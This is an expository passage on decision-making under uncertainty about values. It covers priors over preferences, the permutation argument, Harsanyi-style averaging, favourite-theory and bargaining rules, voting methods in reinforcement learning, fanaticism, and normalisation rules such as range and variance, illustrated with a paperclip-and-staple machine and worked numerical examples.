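To find a reason to prefer one prior, Durand and colleagues impose two conditions on distances between preference relations. Relabelling the outcomes must not change any distance, and a shortest path between two relations must preserve every preference they share. For example, if Alice and Betty both prefer one lottery to another, and Betty gradually persuades Alice to adopt her preferences by the most direct route, Alice should keep that preference throughout. They prove that with four or more outcomes, the only smooth measure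 of distance that meets both conditions is the ordinary one on a sphere, up to a constant factor. This distance defines a uniform prior. The proof fails with three outcomes, where the preference relations form a circle and the conditions also allow distances measured by t, which produce the second prior.

Even with four or more outcomes, the theorem only singles out a way of measuring distance, which doesn't imply that an agent should believe the resulting prior. Drawing four utilities independently between 0 and 1 also treats the outcomes alike, but gives a different distribution over the sphere. Durand and colleagues want a neutral reference for voting theory that they can compare with the preferences of actual populations, and they don't claim that their distribution describes real preferences. If they had further information, such as where candidates stand on a political spectrum, they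 would build it in.

### From directions to an average

A prior over utility functions determines a prior over directions, because each function that isn't constant has exactly one direction. But a prior over directions doesn't determine a prior over utility functions. Suppose we draw the three cities' utilities between 0 and 1, then double all three whenever Cardiff's is the highest. The probability of each preference relation stays the same, but the cities have equal average utilities before the doubling, and Cardiff has the highest average afterwards.

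To calculate an average, the agent also needs a length for each direction, which picks one function from all those that point that way. Suppose it has a credence of 0.52 in the preferences (1, 0, 0), on which only Cardiff has any appeal, and 0.48 in (0, 1, 0.5), on which Bangkok is best and Amsterdam lies halfway between Bangkok and Cardiff. The average utilities depend on which quantity it sets to 1 for both hypotheses:

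| Quantity set to 1 | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Best minus mean | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Distance from the origin, after subtracting the mean | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The agent goes to Cardiff under the first rule and to Bangkok under the other two. General principles of continuity and symmetry don't determine which rule to use. The first two rules both appear in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, the sequel to Armstrong's post, and both satisfy his basic axioms, which require, among other things, that the result vary continuously with the credences and that relabelling the options make no difference.

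The third rule places every preference on the same circle or sphere that defines the uniform prior, but Durand and colleagues warn against treating the rule as privileged for that reason. They compare the functions (0, 0.71, −0.71) and (0.57, 0.22, −0.79), both with a length of about 1. Replacing the first option with the second raises utility by 0.71 under one function and lowers it by 0.35 under the other, but we can't conclude that the gain is larger than the loss, because the lengths serve only to measure distances between preferences.

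If the agent spreads its credence smoothly, using densities also avoids dividing by a credence of zero. Let p(θ) be the density of credence at angle θ and s(θ) the scale there. The density of loudness is p(θ)s(θ) divided by the integral of that product around the circle. Dividing this density by p(θ) gives the scale up to a constant factor. Describing preferences by t instead of by angle multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

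### Symmetric priors leave the agent indifferent

Suppose relabelling the cities changes neither the agent's prior nor its lengths. Then swapping Cardiff and Bangkok in every hypothesis leaves the average utility function unchanged, so the two cities must have the same average utility. The same is true of every other pair, so the average function is constant and the agent is indifferent between all lotteries. This holds for any number of outcomes and for both of the uniform priors above.

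The agent can still prefer some strategies to others. If every function runs from 0 to 1, each city has an average utility of 0.5, but asking which city is best and going there has an expected utility of 1, if the answer is reliable and asking doesn't reduce utility. A less informative answer also helps. If the agent learns only that Cardiff is better than Amsterdam, three of the six rankings remain, all equally probable. The middle city in each ranking has an average utility of 0.5. Cardiff is first in two rankings and second in one, so it averages 5/6, while Bangkok averages 1/2 and Amsterdam 1/6.

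An agent probably should not start from such a prior, though. A reader of *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* objected that real outcomes and strategies have internal structure, which arbitrary relabelling destroys. If the outcomes are different numbers of paperclips, a symmetric prior makes a preference for more paperclips no more probable than any scrambled ordering. The result also depends on how finely we divide outcomes. In a symmetric prior without ties, Cardiff has a 1/3 chance of being the best of three cities. Splitting Amsterdam into two outcomes, one for each of two hotels, lowers this to 1/4, although nobody has learned anything about Cardiff.

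### The permutation argument

If the agent assigns a credence of 0.5 to each of two hypotheses, and a single swap of outcomes turns each into the other, there is a case for giving them the same scale because nothing distinguishes them. Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, calls this the easy case, but notes that this reasoning does not apply when the credences are 0.49 and 0.51. He intends his argument to cover unequal credences, and also pairs of hypotheses that no single swap exchanges.

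One hypothesis gives the cities the utilities (1, 0.6, 0), and another gives them (0, 1, 0.6). Both lists contain the same three numbers, so we can introduce the labels "dream holiday", "decent holiday" and "dull holiday", worth 1, 0.6 and 0. On both hypotheses the agent now wants the best holiday, and it is unsure only which label belongs to which city. This looks like ordinary uncertainty about facts, similar to Jill's uncertainty about her drugs, so the agent should maximise expected utility. If p is its credence in the first hypothesis, Cardiff is worth p and Bangkok 1 − 0.4p, so it should choose Cardiff when p exceeds about 0.71. Armstrong's own example has five strategies and two utility functions that look different until he rescales them so that both take the values −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5.

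Cotton-Barratt, one of Armstrong's collaborators, suspected that the argument contained a hidden assumption, because it turns a kind of uncertainty we don't know how to handle into one we do. He guessed that the assumption lay in how Armstrong matched strategies to labels, and that a different matching would usually lead to different recommendations. Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same recommendation. He is right, because renaming the labels also moves the values attached to them, and each hypothesis still contains 1, 0.6 and 0.

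But an earlier step in the argument does compare the two hypotheses, by assuming that a dream holiday is worth 1 whether the city turns out to be Cardiff or Bangkok. The function (0, 2, 1.2) describes the second hypothesis's preferences just as well, and it makes a dream holiday worth twice as much if that hypothesis is true. Armstrong rescales the functions until their values coincide. Only one ratio of scales achieves this, because reordering a list doesn't change its highest and lowest values, so the rescaling fixes the comparison before the matching begins. Someone could defend this step by saying that the preferences give no reason to favour any other ratio. But that defence relies on a principle about what to do without information, and treating the agent's uncertainty as factual doesn't establish that principle.

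The argument also covers few pairs of hypotheses. On the circle, a preference with t = 0.6 has one counterpart in each of the other five arcs, and the argument gives all six the same scale. It doesn't determine their scale relative to a preference with t = 0.5. Nor does it cover a preference and its reversal, because reversing (1, 0.6, 0) gives (0, 0.4, 1), with a middle value of 0.4. Armstrong's theory covers that case with a separate axiom, which requires the function chosen for the reversed preferences to be the negative of the original. He describes the permutation argument as suggestive rather than as proof that each function should be normalised separately.

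### Infinitely many hypotheses or outcomes

Loudness is defined only if the total in its formula is finite. Suppose the agent has an infinite list of hypotheses, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with credences 2^−k and scales 4^k. The credences sum to one, but credence times scale is 2^k. These products (2, 4, 8 and so on) have no finite total, so loudness is undefined for every hypothesis.

Cutting off the list doesn't help, because wherever the agent stops, the least probable hypothesis on the list outweighs all the others together. If the agent considers only the first ten hypotheses, the tenth has a loudness of 1,024/2,046, slightly more than half, although its credence is about one in a thousand. The agent can still compare two strategies that differ on only finitely many hypotheses. But if one strategy achieves the best outcome on every even-numbered hypothesis and the worst on every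 odd-numbered one, and another does the reverse, the running total of the differences goes −2, 2, −6, 10 and keeps swinging more widely.

The scales cause the problem, since functions with a scale of 1 could represent the same preferences and would give loudnesses of 2^−k. Fallenstein and Stiennon avoid it by requiring all utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so no scale can exceed 1, and therefore neither can the total loudness. The agent must still favour some hypotheses over others, because infinitely many equal loudnesses can't sum to 1.

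With infinitely many outcomes, no prior over utility vectors of length 1 can treat every outcome alike, so none can be uniform. The squares of such a vector's entries sum to one. A prior that treated the outcomes alike would give every entry the same average square, and infinitely many equal numbers can't sum to one. Drawing each outcome's utility independently from the same distribution between 0 and 1 does treat them alike, however. So whether a symmetric prior exists depends on which utility functions we use to represent the preferences.

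An unbounded utility function, such as one that values every paperclip equally, has no finite range to normalise, and it can also conflict with continuity. Suppose a lottery yields 2 paperclips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected number of paperclips, so that number is infinite. Ten paperclips for certain is better than none and worse than this lottery, so continuity requires some gamble between the lottery and nothing to be as good as ten paperclips. No such gamble exists, because any positive chance of the lottery makes the gamble's expected value infinite, and with no chance of it the gamble yields nothing.

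A hypothesis that ranks all such lotteries by expected utility and satisfies continuity must therefore have a bounded utility function. There need not be a best outcome, however. For example, if x paperclips have utility 1 − 2^−x, more paperclips are always better, but the utility never reaches 1. Fallenstein and Stiennon's definition of scale covers this case because it uses the tightest upper and lower bounds on the utilities rather than the utilities of the best and worst outcomes.

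If we allow only lotteries with finitely many prizes, a hypothesis on which every paperclip counts equally satisfies all four axioms. The agent could set its unit some other way, for instance by making each paperclip worth 0.1. But suppose this hypothesis has a credence of one in a million, and the utility functions for all the others run from 0 to 1. Ten million extra paperclips then add 1 to the average, which is more than all the other hypotheses together can subtract. A smaller unit only increases the number of paperclips needed.

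## Must an uncertain agent average over its hypotheses at all?

An agent needs scales for its hypotheses only if it averages over them. If it acted on the most probable hypothesis, it would never have to compare a staple's value on one hypothesis with a paperclip's value on another. The main argument that it should average comes from welfare economics. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that if a society and all its members have preferences that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then the society's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, plus a constant.

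The mathematics does not require the preferences to belong to people. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) replaces the members of society with axiologies (theories about which outcomes are better than others) and society with an agent that is unsure which axiology is true. He calls the result the Expected Value Theorem.

### Why the weights must exist

Suppose the machine can also stay off and produce nothing (option N). One lottery is a coin toss between ten paperclips (A) and ten staples (B). Another gives a 5/6 chance of six of each (M) and a 1/6 chance of nothing. With the 0-to-1 functions, both lotteries have an expected utility of 0.5 under either hypothesis. An agent certain of either hypothesis would be indifferent between the lotteries, so the uncertain agent should be too.

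Let U be the agent's own utility function, with its zero placed at N. Indifference between the two lotteries means that

(5/6) · U(M) = (1/2) · U(A) + (1/2) · U(B),

and so U(M) = 0.6 · U(A) + 0.6 · U(B). But 0.6 is the utility of M on each hypothesis. U is therefore the paperclip function multiplied by U(A), plus the staple function multiplied by U(B), and the same formula gives the right values for A, B and N. The agent ranks options by a weighted sum even if it has never thought of averaging.

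This uses only the indifference part of the Pareto condition, which by itself would allow negative weights. A stronger version requires the agent to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever it is at least as good on every hypothesis. Since A and B are each at least as good as N on both hypotheses, neither U(A) nor U(B) can be below zero.

Hänni proves the general case for any finite number of outcomes by treating utility functions as lists of numbers. Suppose U were not a weighted sum of the hypotheses' lists and a constant list. It would then have a nonzero part w at right angles to all of them. Because w is at right angles to the constant list, its entries sum to zero. We can therefore start from a lottery in which every outcome is equally likely, add a small positive multiple of w to the probabilities, and still have a lottery. This change raises the expected value of U, so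 the agent would prefer the new lottery. But the two lotteries have the same expected utility on every hypothesis, so the Pareto condition requires the agent to be indifferent between them. U must therefore be a weighted sum of those lists.

Riedener's version is more complicated because his agent ranks lotteries over pairs of a hypothesis and an outcome, such as "staples are what matters, and there are ten of them". The axioms assign a utility to each pair. The Pareto condition, applied to cases where the agent is certain of one hypothesis, then implies that the utilities of that hypothesis's pairs represent the preferences it describes. The agent must also be able to compare ten staples if staples matter with ten staples if paperclips matter, although it can never choose between them. Riedener thinks such comparisons still make sense.

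### What the weights could be

Harsanyi's theorem shows that the weights exist but doesn't determine them. In the example, U(A) and U(B) can be any non-negative numbers. The theorem also doesn't show that the weights are credences, since credences appear nowhere in its premises. Hänni and Popper (2023) point out in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* that if all the credences are positive, we can present any set of weights as a credence-weighted average by rescaling the functions, as Fallenstein and Stiennon did for loudness. Even the agent that makes staples while 99 per cent confident in paperclips satisfies every premise of the theorem.

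In Riedener's version, the lotteries do contain probabilities for the hypotheses, but the scales come from the agent's overall ranking. He defines a difference in value on one hypothesis as equal to a difference on another if the two count equally in that ranking. One objection is that an agent could, without inconsistency, give one hypothesis more weight than its probability and values justify. Riedener accepts that only his definition rules this out, not the axioms.

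The theorem does restrict which combinations of choices the agent can make. Any single choice among A, B and M is consistent with some set of weights. But if the agent strictly prefers M to both A and B, its staple loudness must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. It must then also prefer ten paperclips to five staples, because choosing the staples would require a loudness of at least 2/3.

### Giving up a premise

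Anyone who wants to avoid averaging must reject the Pareto condition or one of the axioms. The Pareto condition is controversial when it concerns people. Riedener discusses an objection that Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve raised in 2013. Suppose two people can each have 20 units of some good, or toss a coin that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. Each expects 20.5 from the toss, so the Pareto condition favours it. But someone who cares about equality would prefer 20 each, however the coin lands.

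Riedener finds no convincing counterpart for hypotheses. The nearest candidate is risk aversion, such as taking the square root of each outcome's value before averaging. But an agent that did this would prefer a guaranteed value of 20 to an even chance of 10 or 31, even if it were certain of a hypothesis that ranks the gamble higher.

The agent could instead calculate the expected utility on each hypothesis before taking square roots and averaging. This satisfies the Pareto condition but violates independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between A and B to be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides which it gets. At equal credences, A and B each score 0.5, but the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 on both hypotheses and so scores √0.5, or about 0.71. Tossing a coin can be fairer to people than giving one of them the prize, but fairness doesn't apply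 to hypotheses. Riedener grants that examples of this kind can count against independence as easily as against risk aversion, though he finds the axiom more compelling. In any case, the square-root rule still needs scales, since doubling the staple function raises B's score to 0.71 and leaves A's at 0.5.

Riedener finds completeness the least plausible of the axioms. Suppose one hypothesis values only beauty and another only welfare. Some gain in beauty may seem neither more nor less important than some gain in welfare. If the two gains were equally important, a slightly larger gain in beauty would be more important than the gain in welfare, but it often doesn't seem to be. Riedener therefore proves a version of his theorem without completeness, in which the agent has a set of acceptable weightings and ranks one option at least as high as another only if it ranks at least as high under every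 weighting in the set.

If our agent accepts every staple loudness from 0.3 to 0.7, it prefers six of each to four of each, but it doesn't rank A, B and M against one another. If it accepts every loudness, it keeps only the comparisons on which the hypotheses agree. Such an agent doesn't have to choose exact scales, but it still has to do something with the machine, and its preferences don't determine what.

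### Acting on the most probable hypothesis

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014) defends the simplest alternative, in which the agent does whatever is best on the hypothesis in which it has the most credence. The agent ignores the other hypotheses, so it needs no common scale. Hänni and Popper observe that this is still a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for the favourite hypothesis and 0 for the rest.

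The usual objection is that the rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.51 in the paperclip function, and the machine can make either ten paperclips or nine paperclips and ten staples. The agent makes the ten paperclips, giving up ten staples for one more paperclip. A defender could reply that we can't say how much is at stake on each hypothesis without the common scale that the agent lacks. But the objection doesn't need an exact scale, because an agent that averages would make the same choice only if its scale made a staple worth less than about a tenth of a paperclip.

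The rule also depends on how we count hypotheses. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.4 in paperclips and 0.6 in staples, so it makes staples. We then split the staple hypothesis into two views with a credence of 0.3 each, one on which all staples count equally and one on which red staples count slightly more. Paperclips are now the most probable hypothesis, so the agent switches to making them, although it has learned nothing about what matters. Merging hypotheses that always agree doesn't help, because these two disagree about red staples. An average changes little when a hypothesis splits, because the weights of the parts add up to the original weight, provided both parts keep roughly the original scale.

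If the agent spreads its credence smoothly, every hypothesis has zero credence, so there is no favourite. The agent could look for the peak of the density instead, but its location depends on how we describe the preferences. For the traveller's three cities, the prior that is uniform in angle has no peak. If we describe the same prior by her tipping point t, it peaks at t = 1/2 within each ranking.

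### Ranking the hypotheses

Acting on the favourite hypothesis alone also violates the stricter Pareto condition that Riedener uses. This condition requires the agent to prefer an option that is better on one hypothesis with positive credence and at least as good on all the others. But an agent that acts only on the paperclip hypothesis is indifferent between ten paperclips and ten paperclips with ten staples, even if it has some credence in the staple hypothesis.

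The obvious fix is to let the next most probable hypothesis break ties. The agent then ranks its options lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

A note in Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) shows that this repair violates continuity. In our example, the agent prefers ten of each to ten paperclips alone, and ten paperclips alone to nothing. Continuity requires it to prefer some gamble between ten of each and nothing to ten paperclips alone. But any chance of getting nothing, however small, lowers the expected number of paperclips below ten, and no number of staples can make up for that. The agent would therefore refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of losing its paperclips in return for ten staples, even though it thinks staples are almost as likely as paperclips to be what matters.

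Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, use a lexicographic ranking in a planner, a program that works out a course of action in advance. The people responsible for the system rank the moral theories it should consider, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences. The theories don't need to produce numbers on a common scale, or any numbers at all, so a theory can simply list the duties an action breaks.

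The planner builds on an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how it would look from each of its possible outcomes. Suppose a company can launch a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it launches the product, it will have reason to regret missing the chance to save lives. If it researches the drug, it will have no reason for regret even if the research fails, because it knew the risk and took the better chance. In the earlier method that Kolker and colleagues extend, the program picks the action with the lowest probability of an outcome that gives reason for regret. This avoids adding up values from different theories, but the probability of regret doesn't measure how much is lost in a bad outcome.

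Their test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each of the two hours until his next delivery, or 16 per cent overall. If he steals it, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, 15 per cent that only Hal dies, 15 per cent that only Carla dies and 10 per cent that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting both hours has −8.4. A utilitarian theory therefore favours stealing, while a duty not to steal favours waiting. If that duty had strict priority, no improvement in the odds could justify the theft. If the two theories ranked equally, the planner would need some other way to combine them.

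### Bargaining between hypotheses

Another approach treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Hilary Greaves (2023) studied how an agent could apply bargaining theory to moral uncertainty, including a solution that derives from the mathematician John Nash. In the form that Hänni and Popper describe, the agent chooses the option or lottery with the highest value of

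(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …,

where uᵢ is the expected utility on hypothesis i, pᵢ is the credence in that hypothesis, and dᵢ is the utility of a fallback, meaning what happens if the parties fail to agree. Each bracket is the gain over the fallback.

Rescaling can't change the result. A constant added to uᵢ is also added to dᵢ and cancels. Multiplying both by a positive number k multiplies the whole product by k^pᵢ, which is the same factor for every option.

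Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 in staples and 0.1 in paperclips, and the fallback is to leave the machine off, so the gains are simply the 0-to-1 utilities. B gives no gain on the paperclip hypothesis, so its product is zero. M gives 0.6 on both hypotheses and has a product of 0.6. If the agent makes M with probability q and B otherwise, the paperclip gain is 0.6q and the staple gain is 1 − 0.4q. It therefore maximises

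(0.6q)^0.1 × (1 − 0.4q)^0.9.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.1/q = 0.36/(1 − 0.4q), so q = 0.25. The solution is a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of B and a 25 per cent chance of M. Its gains are 0.15 for paperclips and 0.9 for staples, and the product is about 0.75.

An averaging agent would also be willing to choose this lottery if its staple loudness were 0.6, because B, M and every lottery between them then score 0.6, while A scores 0.4. So the bargaining rule does give the hypotheses weights. They are proportional to credence divided by gain, which here is 0.9/0.9 = 1 for staples and 0.1/0.15 = 2/3 for paperclips. A hypothesis on which the agent gains little counts for more than its credence suggests. And since the gains depend on what the machine can do, so do the weights:

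| Compromise available, besides A and B | Lottery chosen | Implied staple loudness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% B, 10% A | 0.5 |
| Six of each | 75% B, 25% M | 0.6 |
| Eight of each | 50% B, 50% eight of each | 0.8 |

The agent's credences and both preference relations are the same in every row. The rule needs no loudness fixed in advance only because it assigns a new one to each set of options.

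Bargaining also violates independence. An agent that satisfies the axiom never strictly prefers a lottery between two options to both of them, but here the lottery beats both B and M. This violation can leave the agent worse off by its own standards. Hänni and Popper give an example with two decisions, which we can adapt to a pair of machines. Suppose the credences are equal and each item adds the same amount of utility. One machine can make ten paperclips or ten staples, and the other can make twenty paperclips or ten staples. If the agent bargains over each machine separately, it tosses a coin both times and expects 15 paperclips and 10 staples in total. Using the first machine for staples and the second for paperclips would give it 20 paperclips and 10 staples, which is better on one hypothesis and just as good on the other.

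Bargaining over both machines at once leads to this better plan. But to avoid such losses in general, the agent would have to bargain once over a single plan that covers every decision it might face.

The rule also needs a fallback. When people negotiate, the fallback is usually what will happen if they walk away, but an agent's hypotheses don't really negotiate. Hänni and Popper list several candidates from Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, including the worst outcome on each hypothesis, doing nothing, and picking a hypothesis at random with probabilities equal to the credences. In our example, doing nothing is the worst outcome on the 0-to-1 functions, so the first two candidates coincide. Picking at random would make the fallback 0.1 for paperclips and 0.9 for staples, which would lower the chance of M from 25 to 17.5 per cent. According to Hänni and Popper, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves find averaging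 the most plausible approach.

### Voting in a learning system

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Ecoffet and Lehman tested two voting methods in small simulated worlds. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replace the single reward function with one function for each moral theory. Wᵢ(s, a, s′) is the value theory i assigns to taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total value under theory i if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its actual policy, which is a compromise between the theories. The credence in each theory, Cᵢ, is fixed in advance, for instance by the designer or a survey.

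The agent could use the sum of the Cᵢ · Wᵢ as its reward, but its choices would then depend on the theories' units. Ecoffet and Lehman look for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, regardless of its scale.

In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode (one run of the simulation). At every step, a theory can spend votes for or against each action. The program multiplies each theory's votes by the agent's credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. A separate learner casts the votes for each theory, and training aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which no learner could do better by changing only its own votes. Despite the name, the method doesn't use Nash's bargaining product.

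Variance voting gives the learners no tactical choices. It picks the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the actions available in s, and σᵢ² is the variance of Qᵢ across actions, averaged over the states that the agent can encounter. This is averaging again, with a normalisation rule that sets the scales by variance.

The simulated worlds are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. In the simplest version, the agent can let it hit X people or switch it to a track where it will hit one. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always determined the agent's choice, however large X was, because each learner had reason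 to spend its whole budget on the one decision. When the agent faced two trolley problems on a single budget, without knowing how many people the second would involve, Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. Variance voting was sensitive to the stakes in both cases.

Another version adds the option of pushing a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, and puts two people on the side track:

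| Theory | Push the man | Switch (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is a natural compromise if X is large, but under Nash voting the agent never switched, apart from minor glitches. It took the option ranked highest by whichever theory had more credence. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the learners without information about which theory they were competing against, the agent sometimes switched, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the cause. Under variance voting, the agent switched whenever the credences were fairly close, and did so more often as X grew.

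Variance voting did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option to the simple version, with a value of −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Neither theory would choose this option, but it increased the utilitarian theory's variance more, which shrank that theory's other differences in value. In many cases the agent then stopped switching the trolley and did nothing. Nash voting was unaffected. In a world this simple, the program could delete the doomsday option before voting, but they don't see how to extend this to more complex cases.

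Ecoffet and Lehman set the theories' values by hand, so the experiments show how the two methods behave but not which would handle real moral theories better. Training was also often unstable under Nash voting. They don't recommend either method over the other, and they expect any method to involve some trade-off because of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It implies that a deterministic voting system can't meet all of three conditions: no single voter always decides the outcome, the system never picks an option when every voter prefers another, and adding an option never makes the system switch between the existing ones. Variance voting violates the third condition, and they suspect but haven't proved that Nash voting violates the second. The later planner by Kolker and colleagues also addresses conflicting theories but replaces the credences with its ranking, so it can't represent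 one theory as slightly more probable than another.

An agent with fixed, positive loudnesses for all its hypotheses meets all three conditions. A doomsday option would get a low score without changing the other options' scores. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because the theorem assumes no information about how the strengths of different voters' preferences compare, and fixed loudnesses provide that information.

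## Can a normalisation rule fix the scales?

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in the average view and 0.01 in the total view. In an otherwise empty universe, it can create either one person with a wellbeing of 2 or a thousand people with a wellbeing of 1 each. Stuart Armstrong uses this case to show what can happen if the agent weights the two theories' numbers by its credences without rescaling them. Creating one person is worth 2 on both views, so its expected value is 2. Creating a thousand people is worth 1 on the average view and 1,000 on the total view, so its expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The agent creates the thousand people, and would do so at any credence in total utilitarianism above about one in a thousand.

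Armstrong then adds "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average wellbeing by two to the power of the population. The agent gives it a credence of 10^−102. The agent can now also create ten thousand people with a wellbeing of 0.000001 each. Under exponential utilitarianism this option is worth about 10^3004, which adds about 10^2902 to its credence-weighted average. The agent therefore picks it, although it is the worst of the three options under both of the other hypotheses.

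A normalisation rule is meant to prevent this by picking one utility function to represent each preference relation, for example by setting its range to 1. Over the first two options, creating the single person then has utility 1 on the average view and 0 on the total view, while creating the thousand people has utility 0 and 1. The weighted averages become 0.99 and 0.01, so the agent creates the single person.

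### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a decision method fanatical if hypotheses with very low credence can dominate it by assigning enormous values to the options. Szabo, Such and colleagues define this formally in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2024). A method is k-fanatical if, whatever hypotheses and options the agent starts with, we can add hypotheses with a combined credence of at most k that determine the agent's ranking on their own, even when the original hypotheses give a different ranking. They prove that averaging is k-fanatical for every k above zero.

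One proposal is to replace the average with the median of the values that the hypotheses give an option, weighted by credence. This method isn't fanatical for any k below one half, but a hypothesis with a credence above one half decides everything, however much is at stake on the others. The median also requires the agent to know the hypotheses' zero points as well as their units, while averaging requires only the units. Suppose three equally probable hypotheses give one option the values 0, 1 and 5 and another the values 2, 0.5 and 0. The medians are 1 and 0.5, so the first option wins. Subtracting 10 from both values on the third hypothesis leaves its preferences unchanged, but the medians become 0 and 0.5, so the second option wins.

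Szabo and colleagues deny that we can simply normalise away large differences in magnitude, because a theory's large numbers may express how strong a duty is. Their proof therefore assumes that all values already lie on a common scale. If the numbers represent only preferences, we can rescale each hypothesis's utilities to a range of 1, and averaging is no longer fanatical in their sense. For example, if the agent starts with a single hypothesis, adding new hypotheses with a combined credence below one half can never make it prefer the worst option under the original hypothesis to the best.

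### Six rules

Ted Lockhart proposed the range rule in 2000, which makes it the oldest of these rules in the literature on moral uncertainty. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli each suggested an alternative, mainly to show that choosing the range was arbitrary. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord add three more and argue for one of them, the variance rule. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* is based on their article.

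Let u₁, …, uₙ be the utilities of n options, m their mean and med their median. Each rule rescales the utility function until one measure of its spread equals 1. The table compares two hypotheses about the utilities of 100 options. The "even split" hypothesis gives 50 options a utility of 1 and the other 50 a utility of 0. The "outlier" hypothesis gives one option a utility of 1, another a utility of 0 and the remaining 98 a utility of 0.5.

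| Rule | Quantity set to 1 | Even split | Outlier | Outlier's scale relative to even split's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max u − min u | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean (Sepielli) | max u − m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean-min (Sen) | m − min u | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance | √((1/n) Σ (uᵢ − m)²) | 0.5 | 0.07 | 7.1 |
| Mean absolute difference | (1/n²) Σ Σ \|uᵢ − uⱼ\| | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | (1/n) Σ \|uᵢ − med\| | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 |

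The quantity in the fourth row is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so setting either to 1 gives the same result. (If all options have the same utility, every quantity is 0 and the rules leave the function alone.)

The choice of rule can change what the agent does. Suppose it has equal credence in the two hypotheses and must choose between two of the 100 options. The first is worth 1 on the even-split hypothesis and 0.5 on the outlier hypothesis. The second is worth 0 on the even-split hypothesis and 1 on the outlier hypothesis. Under the range rule, the first option averages 0.75 and the second 0.5, so the agent takes the first. Under the variance rule, the agent takes the second, because its half-unit advantage on the outlier hypothesis counts about 3.5 times as much as its one-unit disadvantage on the even-split hypothesis.

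The two rules that measure from the mean to one extreme treat opposite preferences differently. If 99 options have a utility of 1 and one has 0, the mean is 0.99, which is 0.01 below the maximum. If we reverse the preferences, the mean is 0.99 below the maximum. The max-mean rule therefore gives the first hypothesis 99 times the scale of its reversal, and the mean-min rule does the opposite. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both rules for this reason. Leicht (2023) proposes giving each theory the same total utility across the options. But adding a constant to every utility changes the total, so this also requires a zero point. If we set the worst option to zero, the result is Sen's rule.

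One objection to the range rule is a case about a woman called Sophie. She has a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Her remaining 0.01 is in an absolutist theory on which every act is either right or wrong, and lying is always wrong. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. On the range rule, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. If a happy life counts as 1 and a life of agony as −1, that is a loss of 20 billion, while saving a family of four is worth only 4. The range rule therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

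The variance rule helps Sophie only if extreme options are improbable enough. Suppose the absolutist theory divides her possible options evenly. Suppose also that the two utilitarian extremes are equally probable, with combined probability p, and that her other options differ by only a few lives. The standard deviation of the utilitarian function is then about 0.5√p times its range. Under the rule, Sophie should lie only if p is below about 4 in 10^16, so she should still tell the truth if p is one in a million.

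### Two accounts of equal say

Sen and Sepielli argued that there is no reason to pick one rule over another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that we can judge a rule by whether hypotheses with equal credence have equal influence on the agent's decisions, which they call "equal say". A rule that matches theories on one shared good can fail this test badly. If we scale average and total utilitarianism to agree about worlds containing one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every decision in a world of billions. If we scale them to agree about worlds of 10^100 people, average utilitarianism does instead.

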